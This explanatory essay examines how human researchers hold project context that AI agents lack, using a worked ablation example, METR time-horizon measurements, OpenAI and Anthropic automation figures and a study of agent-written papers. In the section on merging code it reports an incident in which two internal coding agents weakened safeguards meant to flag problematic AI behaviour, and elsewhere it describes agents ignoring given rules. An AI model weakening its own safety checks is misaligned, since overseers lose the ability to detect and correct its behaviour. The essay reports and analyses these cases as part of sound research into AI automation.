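# Human researchers as holders of project context for AI agents in AI research

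## Project context and why AI agents lack it

Companies that develop large AI models now use them as agents in their own research. An agent is an AI model that works on a task through many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal (a text window for giving a computer commands). A researcher gives an agent a task that may take minutes or days, checks the result and assigns the next one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. They also remember the project from one task to the next, which agents mostly cannot do.

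### An ablation in the fifth month

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher has spent four months training language models with an extra term in the training objective, hoping they will handle long documents better. The models do improve, and the team wants to know whether the extra term is the reason. The usual check is an ablation, a run that leaves out one component and keeps everything else the same. The researcher points an agent to the code and asks it to switch off the extra term, train a model and compare the result with the baseline.

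The researcher knows several things that the request leaves out:

- The run in the folder called "baseline" used an older mix of training data. The run that would make a fair comparison sits in a colleague's directory.
- Setting the term's weight to zero does not fully remove it, because another part of the code still uses the quantity. The team deletes the whole module instead, a convention that nobody wrote down.
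- A colleague tried this same ablation in the second month and the training run collapsed. The team had tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, with the extra term in place.
- Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up half a point apart on the main test, so a single run cannot confirm a gain of that size.
- Someone on the team suspects that the whole improvement comes from longer training. The new run therefore has to train exactly as long as the old one, and the score that counts is the one on long documents.

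A capable agent without these facts can write correct code, launch the run and return a table in which the extra term appears to add two points. The table is useless because the models were trained on different data. A very good engineer would probably make the same mistake on their first day.

On that first day, the engineer lacks project context, the knowledge that builds up over a project, including its aims, past results, failed attempts, conventions and the reasons for earlier decisions. The engineer does bring general skill from elsewhere, such as the ability to delete a module without breaking the training code. Research judgment is skill at choosing questions, reading ambiguous results and dropping bad lines of work. In the example, deciding whether the ablation deserves a week of computing time would take research judgment.

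These overlap in practice, since a researcher who has watched ten runs fail will interpret the eleventh differently. A rough test is to give the agent the missing facts in writing. If the agent then does the work correctly, the problem was missing context.

Some failures clearly have a cause other than missing project context. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Missing context can hardly explain the philosophy result, because the task has no project behind it.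 The cause of the evaluation result is less clear, because what METR's staff find useful must depend partly on what they have already built and tried.

### Why a new job starts from nothing

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer normally freezes the weights when training ends, and every job then uses a copy of them, so nothing that happens during the ablation changes them. If an agent discovers on Tuesday that the zero setting leaves part of the extra term in place, Wednesday's agent won't have that discovery in its weights.

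An agent can pick up a great deal within a single job, because the request, the files it opens, the output of its commands and its own earlier steps all go into its context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. The window's size is limited and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), staff at the research institute Epoch AI describe real research as coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. At roughly ten tokens a line, that much code comes to ten million tokens, while leading models have windows of about a million. That estimate covers only the code, which is the part of a project that someone has written down. When a long job fills the window, the software around the agent has to cut or summarise the older material, and a new job starts with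 a new window.

The remaining option is written notes. Many teams keep a file of instructions alongside their code, which the agent's software loads at the start of each job, and some systems let agents write their own memory files or search records of earlier work. Notes work well for conventions. If one line says to delete the module, Wednesday's agent deletes it. They work less well for the rest of the list. Failed attempts often leave no trace in the code. A note about the data mix goes out of date as soon as the mix changes, and the agent still has to find the right note among hundreds. The researcher learned about the half-point variation between runs by watching thirty of them, and may never have thought to write it down.

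People absorb project context without trying, but AI agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training. Notes are a weak version of it. A stronger version would update the model's weights from the agent's own work, but developers have been slow to adopt this because simple methods tend to damage abilities the model already has. It is also often unclear which parts of a working session are worth learning. Some researchers regard continual learning as the decisive gap between agents and human staff. That claim matters mainly for how long agents will depend on human researchers for project context.

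### What a time horizon measures

Agents' rapid gains on long tasks might seem to make all this a minor nuisance. The usual yardstick for those gains is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

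P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. How long the agent itself runs is another matter, and usually it finishes well before a person would.

As of May 2026, METR's chart showed a time horizon of 16 hours or more at 50% success for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads its 80% horizon as about four hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The suite has few long tasks; after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer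 and more open-ended tasks.

METR makes its tasks self-contained and well-specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context could finish in two hours, and says that someone who already knows the project might need much less time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, likewise bases its method on a person who knows the field but works "without task-specific context". METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do the work an established professional does in an eight-hour day.

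A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, which the pseudonymous critic tuesdaybornwhale discusses in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, gives some idea of how much difference project context makes. It compared outside contractors, models and the usual maintainers on issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. The models' results matched the trend from the benchmark tasks only when task length was measured by the contractors' times. By those factors, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and a little over three hours of a maintainer's time.

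That conversion is crude. It rests on one repository, and the factor should shrink as tasks get longer, because a newcomer spends the first hours learning the code and then speeds up. For a task of several weeks, dividing by 18 probably gives far too low a figure.

There is a second reason why a long horizon on self-contained tasks may not carry over into a project. METR's typical multi-hour task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. These tasks require context, but the agent gathers all of it while working. The ablation, however, depends on what a colleague tried in the second month, and an agent could get much better at keeping track of its own work and still have no access to that.

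Benchmarks differ from real work in more than missing context. The limitations METR (2026) lists for the measure include the differences between low- and high-context tasks, well-defined and poorly defined tasks, and clean and messy tasks. According to an Epoch AI essay, real tasks are also bundled together in ways that are hard to separate, and demanding higher reliability can by itself shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. Naam gives the largest estimate of the gap so far. Using data from inside the companies, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts benchmark-based estimates at 41 and 33 times those lengths. His benchmark figures are themselves extrapolated from a general capability score, and the company figures depend on which jobs staff chose to delegate. Missing context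 can account for only part of such a gap, and his comparison doesn't isolate how much.

### Where people and agents stand in the research cycle

To track automation across AI research, Epoch AI drew up a classification of over sixty tasks in six categories, modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about a thousand American occupations by their tasks. Epoch AI gave each task a provisional rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At 4, the person mostly supervises. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. OpenAI adopted the six categories to sort its researchers' use of agents, and its data give a fair picture of the division of labour at one company.

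| Phase | Work it covers | Position at OpenAI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People; high-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | People supply most core ideas; agents have begun to contribute |
| Build | Code and datasets | Agents write code on a large scale; people steer and correct |
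| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Agents watch runs well and launch them much less reliably |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Shared; people judge which results to pursue |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Agents do comparatively well |

Agents' success rates vary considerably even within a phase. They succeed on 79% of jobs that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involve launching them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A plausible reason is that a failing run can be spotted from its metrics, whereas launching one correctly requires the kind of knowledge the ablation did.

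The top two rows need more caution. OpenAI measured the share of planning in tokens, and a decision to drop a project can take a single sentence, so a small share of tokens does not prove a small influence. In interviews reported by Infobae, staff who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still traced every idea they named to a person. These are the recollections of staff at a company with an interest in the subject, but they suggest that the boundary moved within a few months.

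### Three meanings of speedup

People hold the project context, and agents do a growing share of the work. How much faster can research go while a person has to supply the background and check the result for every job? Is that limit permanent, or will faster research produce agents that no longer need the person? Both questions are hard to discuss without saying which speedup is meant, because the word can refer to at least three quantities.

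An agent's speedup on a task is the time a person needs divided by the time the agent needs. If an ablation takes a researcher six hours and an agent one hour, the speedup is six. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week running four ablations and the other 16 reading, meeting and deciding what to do next. With agents, each ablation still takes the researcher an hour of briefing and checking, so the week's work takes 20 hours. The uplift is two, although each ablation takes a sixth as much of the researcher's time.

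Pace of progress is the rate at which an organisation's models improve. It can rise by even less than output, because a team that doubles its output may still have only enough computers for the same number of large training runs. OpenAI expects its overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Its November 2026 follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, sorts the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. Among the outputs, only the index of model capability bears directly on pace, while lines of code and numbers of experiments are closer to uplift.

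Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the clearest example of how far productivity gains from AI can exceed the speedup in AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate over the year from October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Quoting the 12 as the speedup in AI progress would therefore overstate METR's estimate about sixfold. The 1.9 includes the effects of whatever else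 changed at the company, though METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Outsiders can check that attribution only in part, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

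## How a researcher directs agents, from the brief to the accepted result

How much an agent adds to a researcher's output depends first on how often its work is usable. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working without human help for its own research staff finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. On most of these longer tasks, either a person still stepped in or the job failed.

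### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI described its method in September. An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain and dropped chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Google DeepMind has since published a similar chart, though Naam notes that it covers only one period.

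Leaving out the uncertain cases could bias the result, and it is hard to know in which direction. A training run that starts or crashes leaves a clear record, and agents may do better on that kind of work. There may be no verdict when a frustrated researcher abandons a session, or when someone uses a good result without comment. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

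The September data run from January to July and include successes in which a person helped. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures of 46% and 35% cover only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The other 65% of the longer tasks therefore include tasks that succeeded after a person wrote a single sentence, as well as tasks that failed. OpenAI had updated its method by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one overall success rate.

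### Choosing the job and cutting it out

The ablation from the fifth month takes six hours by hand, or one hour of the researcher's time with an agent. An invented but plausible split of that hour is 5 minutes to choose the job, 15 to write the brief, 10 to answer questions and correct the agent midway, 20 to check the result, and 10 to merge the code and record the result. That hour is the agent's interaction time, the human time that one agent needs per task.

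Choosing takes the fewest minutes and draws on the most knowledge. The researcher has already decided that the extra term needs testing and that the answer is worth the computing time. At this point almost nothing passes to the agent. What remains is to decide whether to delegate at all, and a simple sum helps. Let T be the time the job takes by hand, i the interaction time and p the chance that the agent's result is usable. If the researcher does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected human time is

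i + (1 − p)T

Delegation saves time when i is smaller than pT. For the ablation, p has to exceed one in six, or about 17%. On average, the researcher would have lost about 13 minutes per job at OpenAI's March rate of 13% and gained 66 minutes at October's 35%. The real break-even probably came earlier than those rates imply, because the hour includes some steering, which raises the chance of success above the unaided rate.

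The researcher also has to decide where the job begins and ends. If one agent has to launch a training run and then watch it without a check in between, OpenAI's success rates of 35% for launching and 79% for watching imply about a 28% chance that both succeed, assuming the two outcomes are independent. A researcher can avoid most of that risk of failure by spending three minutes confirming that the run has started correctly before leaving the agent to watch it.

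Dividing the work badly can also separate tasks that belong together. If one agent trains the model with the extra term and another trains it without, they may choose different data mixes. Both runs would finish properly, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the extra term.

### Writing the brief

A brief is the instructions and background that a researcher gives an agent at the start of a task, and it contains most of the context the agent gets from the researcher. A good brief for the ablation might run to ten sentences. It turns the facts missing from the first request into instructions, such as to use the fair baseline at a given path and to do three runs from different random starting points. Writing it takes a quarter of an hour, and the researcher spends most of that time remembering the facts and only a few minutes typing.

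Briefs usually fail by leaving something out. After four months on the project, the researcher no longer notices that others have to be told about the data mix. Some requests are also ambiguous, or impossible as written. Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI allows for such requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. An ambiguous request is a fault in the brief, so the people who wrote the requests probably caused some of the failures in OpenAI's figures. Naam says the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

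A 15-minute brief isn't worth writing for a ten-minute task, so researchers describe small tasks in a line or two, and the agent relies on what it can find in the code and the team's instruction files. Researchers can spend less time on briefing if the agent first reads the code and writes a plan for them to correct. It is much easier to notice a wrong folder in a plan than to remember, unprompted, that a folder's name is misleading.

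### Questions and corrections along the way

Once the agent is working, it and the researcher exchange context. In the ablation, the agent reports that the training loss has shot up after two thousand steps. The researcher recognises the problem from the project's second month and replies that the learning rate was tuned with the extra term in place, so the agent should halve it and start again. The reply takes a minute to write, and without it the agent might spend the night trying other remedies.

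OpenAI found that in four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, as this one did, a person had usually stepped in at least once. A count of interventions doesn't show how much effort each one took, since a one-line answer counts the same as an hour of joint debugging. It also doesn't show whether the person supplied a missing fact or corrected poor work.

The worse failures happen when the agent doesn't ask a question. An agent that finds a folder called "baseline" has no obvious reason to ask whether it is the right baseline, so it makes a reasonable guess and carries on, and the job looks to the researcher as if it is going well. When an agent does ask, the researcher may take a while to answer because they have other work and other agents. According to Infobae (2026), two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

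Correcting an agent in the first ten minutes wastes almost none of the run, while making the same correction after the run has finished wastes all of it. It therefore makes sense to ask the agent to stop and report just after launch, when the researcher can already check the data path, the training length and the first few hundred steps.

### Checking the result

When the agent returns code, logs, a table of scores and a fluent summary, how well the researcher can check them depends on what the researcher already knew about the project. For example, the agent might report a two-point gain over a baseline that was trained on an old data mix. A researcher who remembers that mix can spot the mistake from the baseline run's path in half a minute, while a reviewer who doesn't would have to repeat much of the work to find it.

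TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. Some of the company's researchers complained of "AI slop", meaning low-quality output that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

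The break-even sum for the ablation assumed that the researcher always notices a bad result. Suppose instead that one bad result in twenty goes unnoticed and takes the team a 40-hour week to undo. Each failed job then adds two hours of work on average. With 65% of jobs failing, that comes to 78 minutes per delegated job, more than the 66 minutes that delegation saved. These numbers are invented, and people also make mistakes in their own experiments, so the true penalty for using an agent comes from the difference between the two error rates. Still, a small rate of unnoticed errors can cancel a large time saving, so a researcher who checks less to save time may not save any overall.

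Researchers can make checking easier by asking for evidence along with the answer. An agent can print the data mix, number of steps and learning rate of two runs side by side, and a person can read those three lines faster than the code that produced them. Automated tests help when a result can be checked by a number, but they help less in judging whether the experiment tested the right thing.

Companies already rely almost entirely on software to check agents for dangerous behaviour. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a monitor at Anthropic screens agents' actions before they run, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These monitors would not catch an agent that compares its model with the wrong baseline, because that mistake isn't dangerous.

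### Merging the change and recording what came out

Merging means adding the agent's code to the shared version that the whole team uses. After the ablation, the researcher might merge a new option that removes the extra term cleanly, so the next person can run the same test by changing one setting. The researcher passes context to colleagues at this step, because they need to know what the change does, why the zero setting was misleading and what else depends on the module. Merging takes the researcher a few minutes and a colleague a few more.

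Those minutes add up when agents write most of the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review became the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude generated more code. A reviewer with forty changes waiting will be tempted to check only that the tests pass. That would miss some important problems, because code can weaken a safeguard and still run without errors. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's incident report of 20 October described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

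Recording is the easiest step to skip, because it takes the researcher's time now and benefits someone else later. A useful entry for the ablation is short, giving the result with its spread across random seeds, the learning rate that worked and the location of the fair baseline. Without it, the next agent starts where this one did. A wrong entry may be worse than none, because if the agent saves "the extra term adds two points" to its memory file before anyone has checked the comparison, later agents will treat the claim as settled. The researcher may also learn less than if they had run the experiment themselves.

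Good records can reduce the human work needed on the next job. In *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast*, OpenAI describes the work of engineers who investigate slowdowns in its services and had built more than 30 diagnostic tools over the years. At first, an engineer had to choose among the tools and steer Codex through each investigation. The team then wrote its method into a shared "skill", a set of reusable instructions that explains which tools exist and when to use them. The skill also has Codex establish when the slowdown began, which requests it affected and whether a deployment or configuration change could explain it. The engineers tested the skill on past slowdowns and refined it until Codex could go from an alert to a diagnosis in a single run for the types of slowdown they had targeted.

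The engineers then found that they were mostly copying alerts into Codex and pasting its findings into Slack, so they automated that as well. Each alert now opens a task. An agent investigates, writes its findings into the task and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. After the fix goes live, another agent picks up the same task and checks whether speed has returned to normal. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600, roughly 35%. Some of the rest may have been false alarms.

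This example comes from engineering, and research will be harder to treat the same way. Slowdowns recur, so one set of instructions is useful hundreds of times. Old slowdowns with known causes can serve as tests, and measuring speed shows whether a fix worked. In research, a team may run a particular ablation only once, and its lesson may apply only to a module that the team deletes a month later. Still, the example shows that engineers can write down at least some of what they know well enough that agents no longer need steering, provided the team has a reason to make the effort.

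### Which jobs agents finish alone

OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work is a rough check on how much success depends on context. Its November report gives 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, in addition to the two rates for training runs. The Russian technology site iXBT gives two more rates in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and TechRadar gives rates for three broader categories. The data cover August to October. The last column of the table is an interpretation that does not come from OpenAI.

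| Kind of work | Success without help | Where the necessary facts mostly are |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Live metrics and logs |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Code and internal documents |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% | Results and drafts already at hand |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% | Data in files; the purpose of the experiment often with people |
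| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% | Shared code, plus the team's conventions |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Settings and conventions, many of them unwritten |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Partly in someone's idea of what the environment should teach or test |
| Inference and serving code | 25% | Code and hardware behaviour |

The order fits the idea that agents do well when they can see the facts and badly when the facts are only in someone's head. The 72% for technical questions is especially relevant because those questions are often about the company's own systems, so an agent that answers them has found written project context by itself. OpenAI's September report gives similar evidence. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts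 in a main internal support channel also fell, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. So agents have started to supply researchers with context about documented infrastructure.

Inference and serving code fits the idea less well. It has the lowest success rate, yet its goals are fairly easy to state: the software should give the same answers faster or more cheaply. Agents may fail there because the work is technically hard and the standard for acceptance is high. Job length could also explain part of the pattern. If monitoring jobs tend to be short and serving jobs long, the longer jobs would have lower success rates whatever context they needed. A better test would compare jobs within the same kind of work, giving half a full brief and half a bare request. If full briefs closed the gap between launching and monitoring, missing context would account for most of it.

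The mix of jobs complicates the rise from March to October as well. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase may not be due to better agents alone. According to the September report, most of the agents' output in January went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in the table with the highest success rates. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and launching, with a 35% success rate. If monitoring goes from a fifth of the jobs to half, the average success rate rises from 44% to 57% even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI's figures separate tasks by length, but a shift like this can happen within a length band.

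Researchers may also have done the opposite, giving agents harder and vaguer work as their confidence grew. OpenAI reports that staff increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. The Next Web (2026), covering an OpenAI paper on Codex, reports that requests for tasks of eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026 while active users grew fivefold, so the number per user roughly doubled. If the jobs within each band also became harder, the measured rise understates the improvement. The two effects work in opposite directions, and it isn't clear from the published figures which is larger. Still, a doubling in seven months is big enough that some real improvement seems very likely.

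### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic has also tried to measure this division of labour with its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", and at level 4 it "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, so roughly two thirds was at "collaborates".

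None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes this level as an AI system identifying a problem, working out what needs doing, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it, all without a person. Even OpenAI's automated slowdown investigations fall short of that standard, because an engineer still reviews the fix.

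Claude models also did the rating. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude graders assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. OpenAI's classifier carries the same risk.

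The choice of records could matter as much as the choice of graders. Slack messages and work logs capture what an agent did in some detail, but much less of what a researcher thought about before writing the request, or of a remark in a corridor that changed the experiment. Graders who read only the records may underrate the human part, though a log full of long human corrections would push their ratings the other way. Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also comes from the scale, since a task that moves from just below "leads" to just above it adds its full weight to the share, however small the change in how people work.

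Anthropic's 26% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46% or 35%, because OpenAI estimates how often individual jobs succeed without help, while Anthropic grades how kinds of work usually get done. A task graded "leads" still has a supervisor. If the ablation were in that group, the researcher would still choose it and check the final table, which together took 25 minutes of the invented hour. The brief would shrink to a high-level prompt, and the agent would have to find the fair baseline in the colleague's directory without being told.

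## Missing context or missing judgment

An agent that compares its ablation with the wrong baseline may not have known that the folder's name is out of date. It may also have lacked the judgment to check the folder before using a night of computing time. A person has to step in either way, and a success rate such as OpenAI's 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Better notes, searchable records or a lasting memory would supply the missing fact, but they would do little for an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from facts it already has.

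For the six-hour job, the time that better notes would save depends heavily on how many failures come from missing facts. With an hour of interaction time and a 35% success rate, a researcher who redoes the failures by hand spends an average of 4.9 hours per job. If missing facts cause four fifths of the failures, perfect notes would raise the success rate to 87% and cut the average to about 1.8 hours. If they cause only one fifth, the success rate would rise to 48% and the average would still be about 4.1 hours.

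Good judgment can also make up for missing context, and vice versa. A careful newcomer who isn't sure which run is the fair baseline will ask, and a researcher who remembers that an idea failed in the second month needs very little judgment to avoid it.

### Two papers written by agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Princeton University, is the most direct test of agents' judgment so far. It introduced a method called shadow evaluation. The team gives an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then asks the researchers who wrote it to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's answer online or have learned it in training.

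They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was about whether a language model's "personas", meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its goal was a detector that raises an alarm when new data differ from the reference data in a way that lowers the model's accuracy.

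Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for computing, a Linux machine and web access. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. An agent could start subagents, keep a research log and request reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from an AI referee that saw only the finished paper. The human authors wrote the question and some background on the field, but deliberately did not hint at which approaches looked promising. During the runs, the team fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

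The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. David Africa, reviewing the personas paper, found the choice of experiments hard to understand and suspected that the agent had chosen them after seeing results. Viet Nguyen, reviewing the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers struggled with the prose. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

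The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own machines. When four rented computers kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. The team had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question on failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early ideas were also good, and both reviewers said those ideas resembled their own first approaches.

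The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods but settled on one after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, then spent most of its remaining time writing up a negative result. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

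### Sorting the failures

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. They don't divide these into context, judgment and following instructions, so the last column of the table is an interpretation. The column also includes creativity under judgment, which some of the researchers would dispute.

| Failure | What the agents did | Likeliest cause |
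|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of what makes research publishable | Tested ideas on small, synthetic or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings | Judgment |
| Uncreative response to problems | Answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims | Judgment |
| Little backtracking | Reran and patched experiments but never started again with a new approach | Judgment |
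| Poor use of time and money | Left more than half of the credit for model calls unspent | Judgment |
| Instruction drift | Broke the page limit, cut exploration short and, in one run, left a paid review unused | Following instructions |

The AI referees provide the best evidence for the first three rows. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own referee never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that human reviewers later made. In the TabPFN run, it noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work. This was Nguyen's main objection, so the agent already had the criticism in writing. But the agent treated serious and minor complaints as roughly equal, and both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. A note about the project's history probably would not have fixed this.

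The agents could also check their remaining time and money at any point, so they weren't missing facts about their resources. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models have learned from human writing how much fits into an hour, and don't account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. When the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

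Instruction drift is harder to classify as missing context or missing judgment. The agents acknowledged the rules early on and later ignored them, and the team partly blames the way agent software summarises older material when the context window fills up. That would make drift a loss of context within a single job, which better software could fix. But in the Codex run, the agent read a file containing nearly all the instructions at every turn and still returned a draft with badly formatted figures and no appendices.

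Missing project context doesn't appear in the table, largely because of how the test was designed. The projects were new to the agents, so there were no earlier runs, unwritten conventions or colleagues' failed attempts to know about. The human authors had also started without project records and built up their knowledge over months. The experiment therefore shows that agents can fail badly for lack of judgment alone, but not how often they fail for lack of context months into a project, when they do most of their work for a research team.

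Even so, the reviews contain two signs of missing context. Nguyen wrote that he knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. One sentence saying so in the brief could have saved the agent several hours. Africa noted in an aside that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, which was partly to create a space of traits that researchers could search and use when training future personas. The background he gave the agent doesn't mention that aim. His other objections would still have applied, since the agent had picked its five main traits by hand and written its own small training sets.

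Repeated OpenClaw crashes also created an accidental experiment on memory. Each time, the team's fix restarted the agent with only its project files and a short summary of the error, so it lost everything else in its context window. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. The run with more restarts did score a point lower, but the runs had different questions and reviewers, so the comparison is very weak evidence either way.

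### How far two papers can carry the argument

Two papers are a small sample, and adding the two pilot runs and the Codex run brings the total to only five runs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, which could have made them harsher than ordinary referees. The AI referees also accepted none of the drafts, which is some reassurance, but the team points out that they may simply reject everything.

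The rules of the test may also have encouraged some of the failures. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which made a negative-results paper an easy way to meet the requirement. They also had far less time than the original authors. The team doubts that more time would have helped, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers mostly complained about the choice of experiments, not their number.

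The interpretation is open to question too. Seven of the twelve collaborators predicted before the runs that if the agents failed, creativity and judgment would be the cause, and people reading long logs can easily find what they expect. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their first conclusions. Outsiders can check the reviews, but the team has withheld detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished.

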